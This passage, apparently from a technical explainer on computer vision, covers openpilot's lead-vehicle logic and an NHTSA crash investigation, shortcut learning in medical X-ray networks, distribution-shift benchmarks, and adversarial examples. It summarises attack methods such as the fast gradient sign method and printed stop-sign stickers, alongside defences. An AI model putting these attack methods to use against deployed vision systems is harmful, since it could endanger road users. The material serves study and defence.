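Gao and colleagues adapted the model for a driving competition in a simulator built from recordings of real roads. They kept openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead and set the car's target speed to the lowest of three values: the intended speed, the highest comfortable speed for the bend and a limit based on the vehicle ahead. If these are 30, 40 and 10 metres per second, the car slows to 10. If the network misses the vehicle ahead, the third value is missing and the target rises to 30.

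When they removed that limit, the number of scenes ending in an at-fault frontal collision rose from 15 to 76 out of 433. Their system therefore relies heavily on a single estimate to avoid hitting the vehicle in front. The researchers had retrained part of the model, and the other vehicles in the simulator only repeated their recorded movements, so these figures are not crash rates for openpilot on the road.

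A crash is also harder to reconstruct without a list of objects. An engineer can log openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead, but no entry in the 256 lists of numbers that the transformer receives is labelled "stopped car".

### The openpilot investigation

On 21 September 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of openpilot and three generations of comma's devices, about 30,000 units in all. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) gives the investigation's reference number as PE26007. In each of the five crashes, a car with a comma device hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured another 11.

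Lambert quotes the regulator's early view that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". This wording leaves open whether the network missed the vehicles or the car reacted too weakly to vehicles it had detected.

News reports also differ on whether the system was running in every crash. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) reports that it was powered on or engaged in all five, while Lambert quotes NHTSA as confirming this only for "multiple crashes". A device can also be powered on without controlling the car.

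Some details of three crashes are public:

- *Missouri, September 2025.* A Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 mph. According to a police report and court papers cited by Honda, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep.
- *Louisiana, February 2026.* A Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle on a highway.
- *Utah, July 2026.* A Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car at about 56 mph.

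The Louisiana crash appears to match one that state police had already described, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. In that crash, the RAV4 hit an empty, marked police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died.

comma told the regulator that the device in the Louisiana crash appeared to have been running third-party software and not its own version of openpilot. IT之家 identifies the software as FrogPilot, a modified copy, or fork, of openpilot. Because openpilot's code is public, anyone can change it and install the result on a comma device. comma's rules forbid forks that weaken the monitoring of the driver or remove the limits on steering and braking commands, but publishing a rule doesn't ensure that every device follows it. NHTSA also wants to know whether drivers were using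 forks, as Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, reports.

comma's statement does not settle who was responsible. A fork may change only the menus and keep comma's driving model, in which case a missed vehicle could still be comma's error. If the fork changed how the car follows traffic, the fault could lie with its developers. And if the manufacturer's cruise control was handling the brakes, neither version of openpilot may have been responsible for stopping the car.

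No one has established a cause for any of the five crashes, and NHTSA has not found a defect. Its investigation is a preliminary evaluation, which it can close, extend or follow with a recall. What the driver monitoring did will also matter in the Missouri crash, because the device has a camera meant to detect drivers who stop paying attention.

Cars using systems other than openpilot have also crashed into stopped vehicles. In March, the NTSB (2026) published an investigation of two fatal crashes in which Fords using the company's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles. It cited alcohol-impaired driving, weaknesses in driver monitoring and deficiencies in how Ford had implemented the system. One technical reason for such crashes is that a stopped car has the same motion relative to a radar sensor as a bridge or a road sign. Engineers have often made cruise control ignore radar echoes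 from stationary objects so that cars don't brake for bridges.

comma itself warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair openpilot's cruise control, and it deliberately limits how hard openpilot can brake, IT之家 reports. Such a limit increases the distance at which the network has to detect a stopped car. From 56 mph, the speed of the Utah crash, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 45 metres. At a gentler 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 104. If the network detected a stopped car 80 metres ahead, the first car would stop in time and the second would hit it.

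## Shortcuts and changed conditions

A network can score well on a test set and still fail in use, because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, such as one hospital, one fleet of cars or one image search. Testing on new pictures from that source can show whether the network has just memorised its training set, but it can't reveal a shortcut (a feature that merely accompanies the object or disease), because the shortcut works in the test pictures too. The shortcut may stop working when the pictures change, for instance at another hospital or in other weather. Researchers call such a change distribution shift.

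### A network that reads the marker

Suppose a hospital has scans of 1,000 patients with a disease and 1,000 without it. A small marker appears on 95 per cent of the scans of patients with the disease and 5 per cent of the other scans, perhaps because the sickest patients go to a scanner whose operators use it. A network that answers "disease" whenever the marker is present classifies 950 sick and 950 healthy patients correctly, an accuracy of 95 per cent. It will do equally well on any test set from that hospital.

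At a second hospital, no scans carry markers and half of the patients have the disease. The network now classifies every scan as "no disease", so it misses every sick patient and its accuracy is 50 per cent.

A network that also learns real signs of the disease can fail in much the same way. Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 80 per cent of sick patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones, and that within each group the shadow and the marker are independent. For a patient with a shadow but no marker, the first hospital's data give

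odds of disease = (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.21

This is a probability of 17 per cent. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network outputs that value, so the best possible network for the first hospital would call this patient healthy. At the second hospital, it would do the same for every sick patient with a visible shadow.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for this problem in 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems.

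| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2 |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2 |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0 |

Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its X-rays were also labelled as showing pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

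The researchers trained a CNN on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai and measured its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two systems combined, but only 0.815 on Indiana's, 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone.

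The combined figure is so high because Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the two collections, while NIH supplied 80 per cent of the other X-rays. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's has an AUC of 0.861.

When Zech and colleagues trained a CNN to tell the hospitals apart, it recognised 99.95 per cent of NIH's X-rays. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but cropping them out wouldn't have stopped it from identifying the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

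To test whether the pneumonia network used this, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. Pneumonia affected 5 per cent of the patients in every set, and only the split of cases between the two systems varied. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 for patients from the two systems and 0.732 for those at Indiana. With rates of 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 for the two systems and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue. The fall is less certain, because only 39 of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia.

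In a clinic, the difference would mean more false alarms. When set to catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, the network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai data wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the X-rays without pneumonia from those two systems, and 77 per cent of those from Indiana.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, many studies reported CNNs that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on the same kind of data. All 112,120 negative X-rays came from NIH, and the 408 positive ones came from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

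DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same dataset. On the other dataset, they had AUCs of only 0.76 and 0.70, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks had the same problem, and it persisted when the researchers counted the Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

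An experiment with side markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body, gives more direct evidence. In one COVID-negative X-ray, the researchers replaced the marker with one from a COVID-positive X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more.

Testing a network at another hospital can miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if men had COVID-19 more often in both datasets, a network could use sex to predict COVID-19 and still do well in the outside test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with chest tubes, which doctors use to treat collapsed lungs and which are easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A network that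 relies on the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived and doesn't have a tube yet.

The COVID-19 networks probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it isn't clear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

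### Three tests from 2019

Photographs of everyday objects have no hospital markers, but they do have typical lighting, backgrounds and camera angles. In 2019 researchers published three test sets that change the pictures while keeping ImageNet's classes:

- *ImageNet-C* adds artificial noise, blur, pixelation and weather such as snow to ImageNet's validation pictures, at five strengths.
- *ImageNetV2* is a fresh sample of photographs of the same 1,000 classes.
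- *ObjectNet* shows objects in unusual poses and rooms. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested ResNet-50 and BiT, a larger ResNet first trained on about 300 million other images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the ImageNet-C changes at full strength.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
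|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 86.2 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 55.5 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 46.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 52.0 |

ResNet-50's accuracy was 50 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and BiT's was 34 points lower. The ImageNet-C figures are for the worst case, and milder blur or pixelation reduces accuracy less.

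### Which gaps have closed

The gap on ObjectNet has mostly closed. DINOv3 scores 9.4 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, compared with 20.9 points lower for its predecessor, DINOv2. PE, a network trained on pictures with captions, scores 9.1 points lower. DINOv3 also does better than DINOv2 on the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C, where Siméoni and colleagues report error scores of 19.6 and 24.1 respectively.

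A detector built on DINOv3 had an average precision of 66.4 out of 100 on COCO-O, which shows COCO's classes under six kinds of shift, and 65.6 on COCO itself. The two sets contain different pictures, so the scores don't prove that the shift didn't reduce accuracy, but an earlier detector dropped from 65.4 on COCO to 63.7 on COCO-O.

ImageNetV2 is the mildest change of the three, but all 12 networks that Siméoni and colleagues list still score lower on it than on ImageNet, by 6.3 to 9.5 points. DINOv3 loses 7.0 points. Some of this may come from harder pictures or wrong labels in the new sample, so it's hard to know how much of the gap a better network could close.

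### Objects in unusual company

A newer test changes only what stands next to the object. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how often two kinds of object appear together in the 117,266 training pictures of COCO that have labelled objects. If p(a) is the share of pictures that contain object a, and p(a, b) the share that contain both, their measure is

NPMI = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −ln p(a, b)

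The normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of two objects is 1 if they always appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never do. Suppose toasters appear in 1 per cent of pictures, microwaves in 2 per cent and both in 0.5 per cent. They appear together 25 times as often as chance predicts, so their NPMI is ln 25 / −ln 0.005 = 3.22 / 5.30 = 0.61. If cars appear in 10 per cent of pictures, but cars and toasters appear together in only 0.01 per cent, their NPMI is −0.25. In COCO's training pictures, toasters and giraffes never appear together, so their NPMI is −1.

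Gairola and colleagues tested five families of models on COCO validation pictures in which an object has typical neighbours and on pictures in which it has unusual ones. All five did worse with unusual neighbours. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for a specialised detector to 11.0 for OpenCLIP. Larger models had smaller gaps, but models trained on more data didn't.

Real photographs may also differ in other ways. For example, a car in a picture with a toaster is probably small and outside the window. The researchers therefore generated 5,523 artificial scenes in which they controlled the objects, and had people check that faulty rendering didn't explain the gaps. This test may understate the problem, because they kept a scene only if SAM 3 had found every object in it, which excluded scenes where an odd combination made SAM 3 miss an object.

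### Equal scores and different failures

In the marker example, using the shortcut raises the test score, so training favours it. Sometimes the shortcut and the real sign work equally well on the training pictures. Suppose every positive scan has both a marker and a shadow, and no negative scan has either. A network can then score 100 per cent by using either the marker or the shadow, and the random starting weights may determine which it uses. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified, meaning that it can return many networks that have equally good test scores but behave differently elsewhere.

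Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On strongly pixelated pictures, accuracy averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so a copy one standard deviation above the average scored about 22 per cent and a copy one below scored about 17. The copies' ImageNet scores did not reliably predict which would do better on the altered pictures. Two copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures.

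BiT's extra training data reduced this disagreement but didn't remove it. Thirty versions of BiT varied by 0.1 points on ImageNet and by 1.9 points on pictures with strongly changed contrast. All 30 started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the last stage of training, so versions trained separately from the start might have varied more.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in ten networks that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On pictures from a type of camera missing from the training set, the networks' AUCs varied more than on the ordinary test set, even after allowing for the smaller number of pictures. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration (agreement between stated probability and actual frequency) for the four familiar cameras, but not for the new one. So a manufacturer who retrains a network can't assume it will behave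 as before under changed conditions, even if its test score is the same.

### Whether more data removes the problem

Researchers disagree about whether more varied training data removes these failures or moves them to rarer cases. The results on ObjectNet and COCO-O support the first view. So does the pneumonia study, in which a network trained on data from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.815 at Indiana, compared with 0.725 for one trained on NIH data alone and 0.756 for one trained on Mount Sinai data alone. But the uncertainty ranges of these three figures overlap.

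More pretraining data doesn't narrow the gap for unusual neighbours, which supports the second view. D'Amour and colleagues also suggest that as networks grow, the remaining errors may increasingly come from choices that the training data don't determine. There are too many combinations of objects to collect examples of them all. COCO's 80 classes form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three, while 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three. Each combination can also occur in different light, weather and positions.

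The evidence on both sides is limited because the models differ in design, size and training method as well as in data. The older tests may also have become easier for a reason that doesn't extend to rare cases. Collections of a billion web images contain plenty of blurred pictures and odd angles, so ObjectNet is probably less of a shift for DINOv3 than it was for ResNet-50. More data does seem to fix failures in the conditions it covers, which is a large benefit, but average accuracy can't show which failures remain. If a network always fails in a condition that affects one picture in 100,000, its measured accuracy falls by only 0.001 percentage points.

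More data from the same sources wouldn't help in cases like the first COVID-19 dataset, because the source would still predict the label perfectly. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also warns that adding data doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. How people collect the data can matter more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as side markers.

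### Augmentation

One remedy is to alter the training pictures so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Gairola and colleagues pasted cut-out objects into other training pictures, preferring objects that rarely appear with the main one. This reduced the performance gap between objects with typical and unusual neighbours by up to 23.0 points on their artificial scenes, but by at most 1.6 points on real photographs. The larger figure partly reflects training for the test, because the method and the artificial test use the same measure of what is unusual.

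Protecting a network against one kind of change can also make it perform worse under another. Ranabhat and colleagues compared their networks with one whose layers were redesigned to suppress noise. That network's accuracy on noisy pictures was 65.5 per cent, against 51.5 for an ordinary ResNet-18, but on pictures with artificial fog it was 64.9 per cent, against 70.8 for the ResNet-18. A car needs to cope with both, and fog and glare have already come up in investigations of Tesla crashes.

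### Reweighting and training across hospitals

Another remedy gives more weight to the cases in which the shortcut is wrong. For the 2,000 scans from the first hospital in the marker example, the weights could be:

| Group | Scans | Weight per scan | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, marker | 950 | 1 | 950 |
| Sick, no marker | 50 | 19 | 950 |
| Healthy, marker | 50 | 19 | 950 |
| Healthy, no marker | 950 | 1 | 950 |

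The network that reads the marker is right only in the first and last groups, so its weighted accuracy is 50 per cent. A network that looks for the shadow still gets 80 per cent, so training now favours it. But reweighting requires somebody to know about the marker and record it for every scan. Any wrong label among the 100 exceptions also counts 19 times as much as one elsewhere. Reweighting cannot help if there are no exceptions, as in the first COVID-19 dataset.

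Sampling can achieve the same thing as weights. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes a network trained on breast scans from the US and the UK. Cancer was present in 0.9 per cent of the US test exams and 31 per cent of the UK ones. The network's AUC was 0.945 on the two sets together, but 0.838 on the US exams alone and 0.892 on the UK exams alone, the same pattern as in the pneumonia study. Another network, trained on pictures that showed only the markers, reached an AUC of 0.691. Drawing equal numbers of cancers from both countries during training reduced the reliance on the source of the exams.

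When Zech and colleagues equalised pneumonia rates across the two training systems, the network's AUC on those systems (0.739) came close to its AUC at Indiana (0.732), mostly because balancing removed the inflated part of the training-system score. Balancing therefore gave a far more realistic estimate of performance at a new hospital, but there is weaker evidence that it improved that performance.

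In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. They found that better data made a sizeable difference, while the choice of network made little. Their advice prevents a network from inferring the label from the hospital alone, but shortcuts can also exist within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a CNN could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its pictures with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the X-rays by hand.

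## Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network misclassify it. The change is often too small for people to see. The failures in the previous section came from accidental differences between training and use, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that make the network fail.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect in image networks like AlexNet. They took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer of their choice. AlexNet classified all the altered photographs as "ostrich", though they look the same as the originals. Across 64 examples, the change averaged 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in brightness. They found such a change for every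 picture and every network they tested.

Random noise causes far fewer errors than deliberate changes. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the network still classified about half correctly. Much weaker deliberate changes reduced its accuracy to zero. These changes also fooled networks they weren't made for. A smaller network misclassified 20.3 per cent of digits altered to fool a larger one, but made no errors on digits with somewhat stronger random noise.

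### How tiny changes add up

The cat score in the four-pixel example near the start used the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. Lower the second pixel by 1 and raise the others by 1, and the score rises by 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.8. In general, if every input may move by at most e, the largest possible change in a linear score is

e × Σ |w|

With four inputs this hardly matters, since "dog" was more than 500 points ahead of "cat". But a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the weights average 0.01 in size and each input moves by one brightness step (1/255), the score changes by

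150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9

Suppose this score is the network's lead for "pedestrian" over "plastic bag", and the lead is 3. With only these two classes, softmax gives "pedestrian" a probability of 95 per cent. The change lowers the lead to −2.9 and the probability to 5 per cent. If each input instead moved up or down at random by the same amount, most of the effects would cancel and the lead would typically change by only 0.015.

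Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this sum as the main cause. Until then researchers had suspected that networks were too irregular or had overfitted. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are too close to linear. A ReLU, for instance, is a straight line on either side of zero, so small changes pass through many layers much as they would through a single sum. Their textbook formula, the fast gradient sign method, is

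x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ J is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, which backpropagation can calculate just as it does for the weights. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

This single step made a CNN misclassify 87.15 per cent of the test pictures in a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6 per cent, so a car that applied the braking rule to such outputs would have no sign of the error.

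The success of such a crude method is good evidence for the linear explanation. That explanation accounts for the size of the effect, but not for why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit this way.

### Patterns that mean nothing to people

One explanation for adversarial examples is that they exploit patterns that are useful for classification. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Networks learn these patterns because doing so lowers the loss, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

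For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is defined as useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average of y × f(x + δ) is still above zero when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for each picture. Suppose one pattern has a strength of 0.5 in the direction of the label, another has a strength of 0.01, and the attacker can shift either by 0.02. The first drops to 0.48 and still points to the right class. The second drops to −0.01 and points to the wrong class, although it was perfectly reliable in unaltered pictures.

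Their main experiment tests whether such patterns are enough to learn from:

1. Train a network normally on CIFAR-10.
2. Alter each training picture slightly, so that the network assigns it to a different class. A picture of a dog might now come out as "cat".
3. Give the picture that new class as its label. To a person, the whole training set now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

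The new network classified 63.3 per cent of the ordinary pictures correctly when the new classes were random, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a second version, all pictures of one class were given the same new class, so a network that learned from what people can see would label every dog a cat, for example, and score close to zero. The accuracy was still 43.7 per cent.

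*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments from researchers invited to respond by the journal *Distill*, along with the replies. Two commentators who had been sceptical repeated the relabelling experiment and both got the effect, so the dispute was about what the result means.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the version with random classes. The alterations also carried traces of robust features, and a linear model using only those features classified 23.5 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. In the version with fixed classes, the same model got 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so that version's 43.7 per cent is the stronger evidence.

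*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples involve no useful pattern. Nakkiran built alterations that fooled one network but left a group of similar networks unaffected. These alterations carried over to a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, against 52.1 per cent for ordinary attacks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network got 2.5 per cent of ordinary pictures right, against 23.7 per cent with ordinary attacks of the same strength.

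He also trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with one label in ten wrong. A simple rule for this task would withstand changes of up to 0.9. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip almost every answer. Many of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so some of the fragility of real networks may also come from memorising wrong labels, though the experiment can't show how much.

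Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to explain every adversarial example. They needed to show only that some come from useful patterns, because fixing bugs won't remove those.

### Later evidence on both sides

The fragile patterns may be less useful than they first seemed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures that contained only these patterns, using one method with labels and three without. With the worst of the four methods, the networks kept 31 per cent of the accuracy that ordinary pictures give, compared with 79 per cent for pictures containing only robust patterns. The researchers conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) raises a milder possibility, that many of them are small pieces of meaningful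 features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often adversarial examples use patterns in the data and how often they exploit quirks of one network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If an altered picture also changes the copies' answers, it probably uses a pattern in the data. If not, it exploits a quirk. Very small alterations often exploited quirks, while larger ones mostly used patterns. After a random flip, crop, slight rotation or change of colour, the network correctly classified about 86 per cent of the pictures designed to exploit quirks, but still misclassified 95 per cent of those from an ordinary attack.

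Crawford and colleagues' results weaken another claim by Ilyas and colleagues, who made a training set meant to contain only robust features and reported that normal training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues attacked such a network with changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained to resist attacks. They found that the supposedly robust set still contained fragile patterns.

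Another possible explanation is superposition. In the earlier example, the network mistook a cat and a dog together for a car. An attacker could similarly add faint traces of many features that together activate the units for something else. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only whether such training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure.

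The two explanations may fit together. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave the same kind of artificial network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. When trained against attacks, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, so it had fewer to fit in. But Elimadi made the weak features 30 times smaller than the strong ones, so an attack of a fixed size would almost certainly swamp them. The network also only had to reproduce its inputs, not classify them.

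On the present evidence, both useful patterns and quirks cause adversarial examples. Defending a network by removing a useful pattern makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures, whereas removing a quirk should not.

### Adversarial training and its price

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, replaces the usual loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

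E is the average over the training pictures, and δ is any change within a set limit. For each picture, a program searches for the change that raises the loss L most, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture.

In the linear example, a lead of 3 for the right class gives an ordinary loss of 0.05, so normal training has almost nothing left to correct. The worst-case lead is −2.9, with a loss of 2.96, so adversarial training keeps pushing the weights towards a smaller Σ |w|. If the search for the worst case takes ten gradient steps per picture, each update needs about eleven runs of backpropagation instead of one.

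In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and his co-authors cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The network still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4 per cent.

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, tests such networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. The table shows the top entry for three tests, plus a strong CNN for ImageNet from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The limit is the most an attack may change any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

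| Test and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (transformer) | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (CNN) | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (CNN) | 75.13 | 44.78 |

The transformer and the CNN are almost level under attack on ImageNet, much as they were in ordinary accuracy. Even the best network gets nearly four in ten pictures wrong when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to four brightness steps. The true error rates could be higher, since an attack designed for one particular network might do better than AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed, because its newest entry dates from 2024.

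Bunzel compared 186 of these networks with normally trained ones. On ImageNet, they were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than normally trained networks of the same design. The top entry was 12.2 points less accurate than the best normally trained network of any design.

Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on how common attacks are. The ImageNet entries average 73.1 per cent accuracy on ordinary pictures and 46.7 per cent under attack. Suppose a normally trained network of the same design scores 81.6 per cent on ordinary pictures and zero under attack. Adversarial training then gives more right answers only if more than about 15 per cent of all pictures are under attack. The share of attacked pictures from a car's camera will hardly ever come near that level. But this comparison treats all errors alike,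 and an attacker would choose the pictures in which an error does most harm.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a better search might always find a change that works. Randomised smoothing does offer one. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and lets the network vote. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the winner can't change as long as the attacker's alteration is shorter than

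R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the proof in 2019. It uses the fact that altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, all the copies that the network assigns to another class lie on the far side of a flat boundary, and the cloud has to move by R before half of it crosses.

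With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, so the guarantee covers a change of up to 0.58, or 148 brightness steps, if an attacker changes only one of the 150,528 numbers. If the attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee covers less than 0.4 of a step each. A sticker that changes 1,000 numbers by half the full range makes an alteration of length 15.8, far outside the radius.

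The method would also require a car to run the network 30,000 times a second, assuming 1,000 noisy copies per frame and 30 frames per second. The guarantee is only that small changes to the image won't change the answer, which may be wrong to begin with. Formal verification is meant to give similar guarantees by analysing the network's calculations instead of sampling its outputs.

### Stickers on stop signs

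An attacker on the road has to change the scene because they can't edit the camera's pixels. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues did this with RP2, an attack that uses printed stickers to hide a stop sign from a detector. It worked 63.5 per cent of the time on the network they had designed it for, but only 18.9 per cent on others. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition.

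In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how far such results carry over to four recent car models from leading brands in the US. They rebuilt RP2 and two later attacks, with two versions of each. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign type and attack version. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times.

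| Attack | Success on other networks, as first reported (%) | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs and the rest never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The attack with the best laboratory results failed every time. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car.

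Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence, but they all took place in bright sunshine at 5 mph, and a car passing at normal speed has less time to recognise the sign.

### Why the laboratory results carried over poorly

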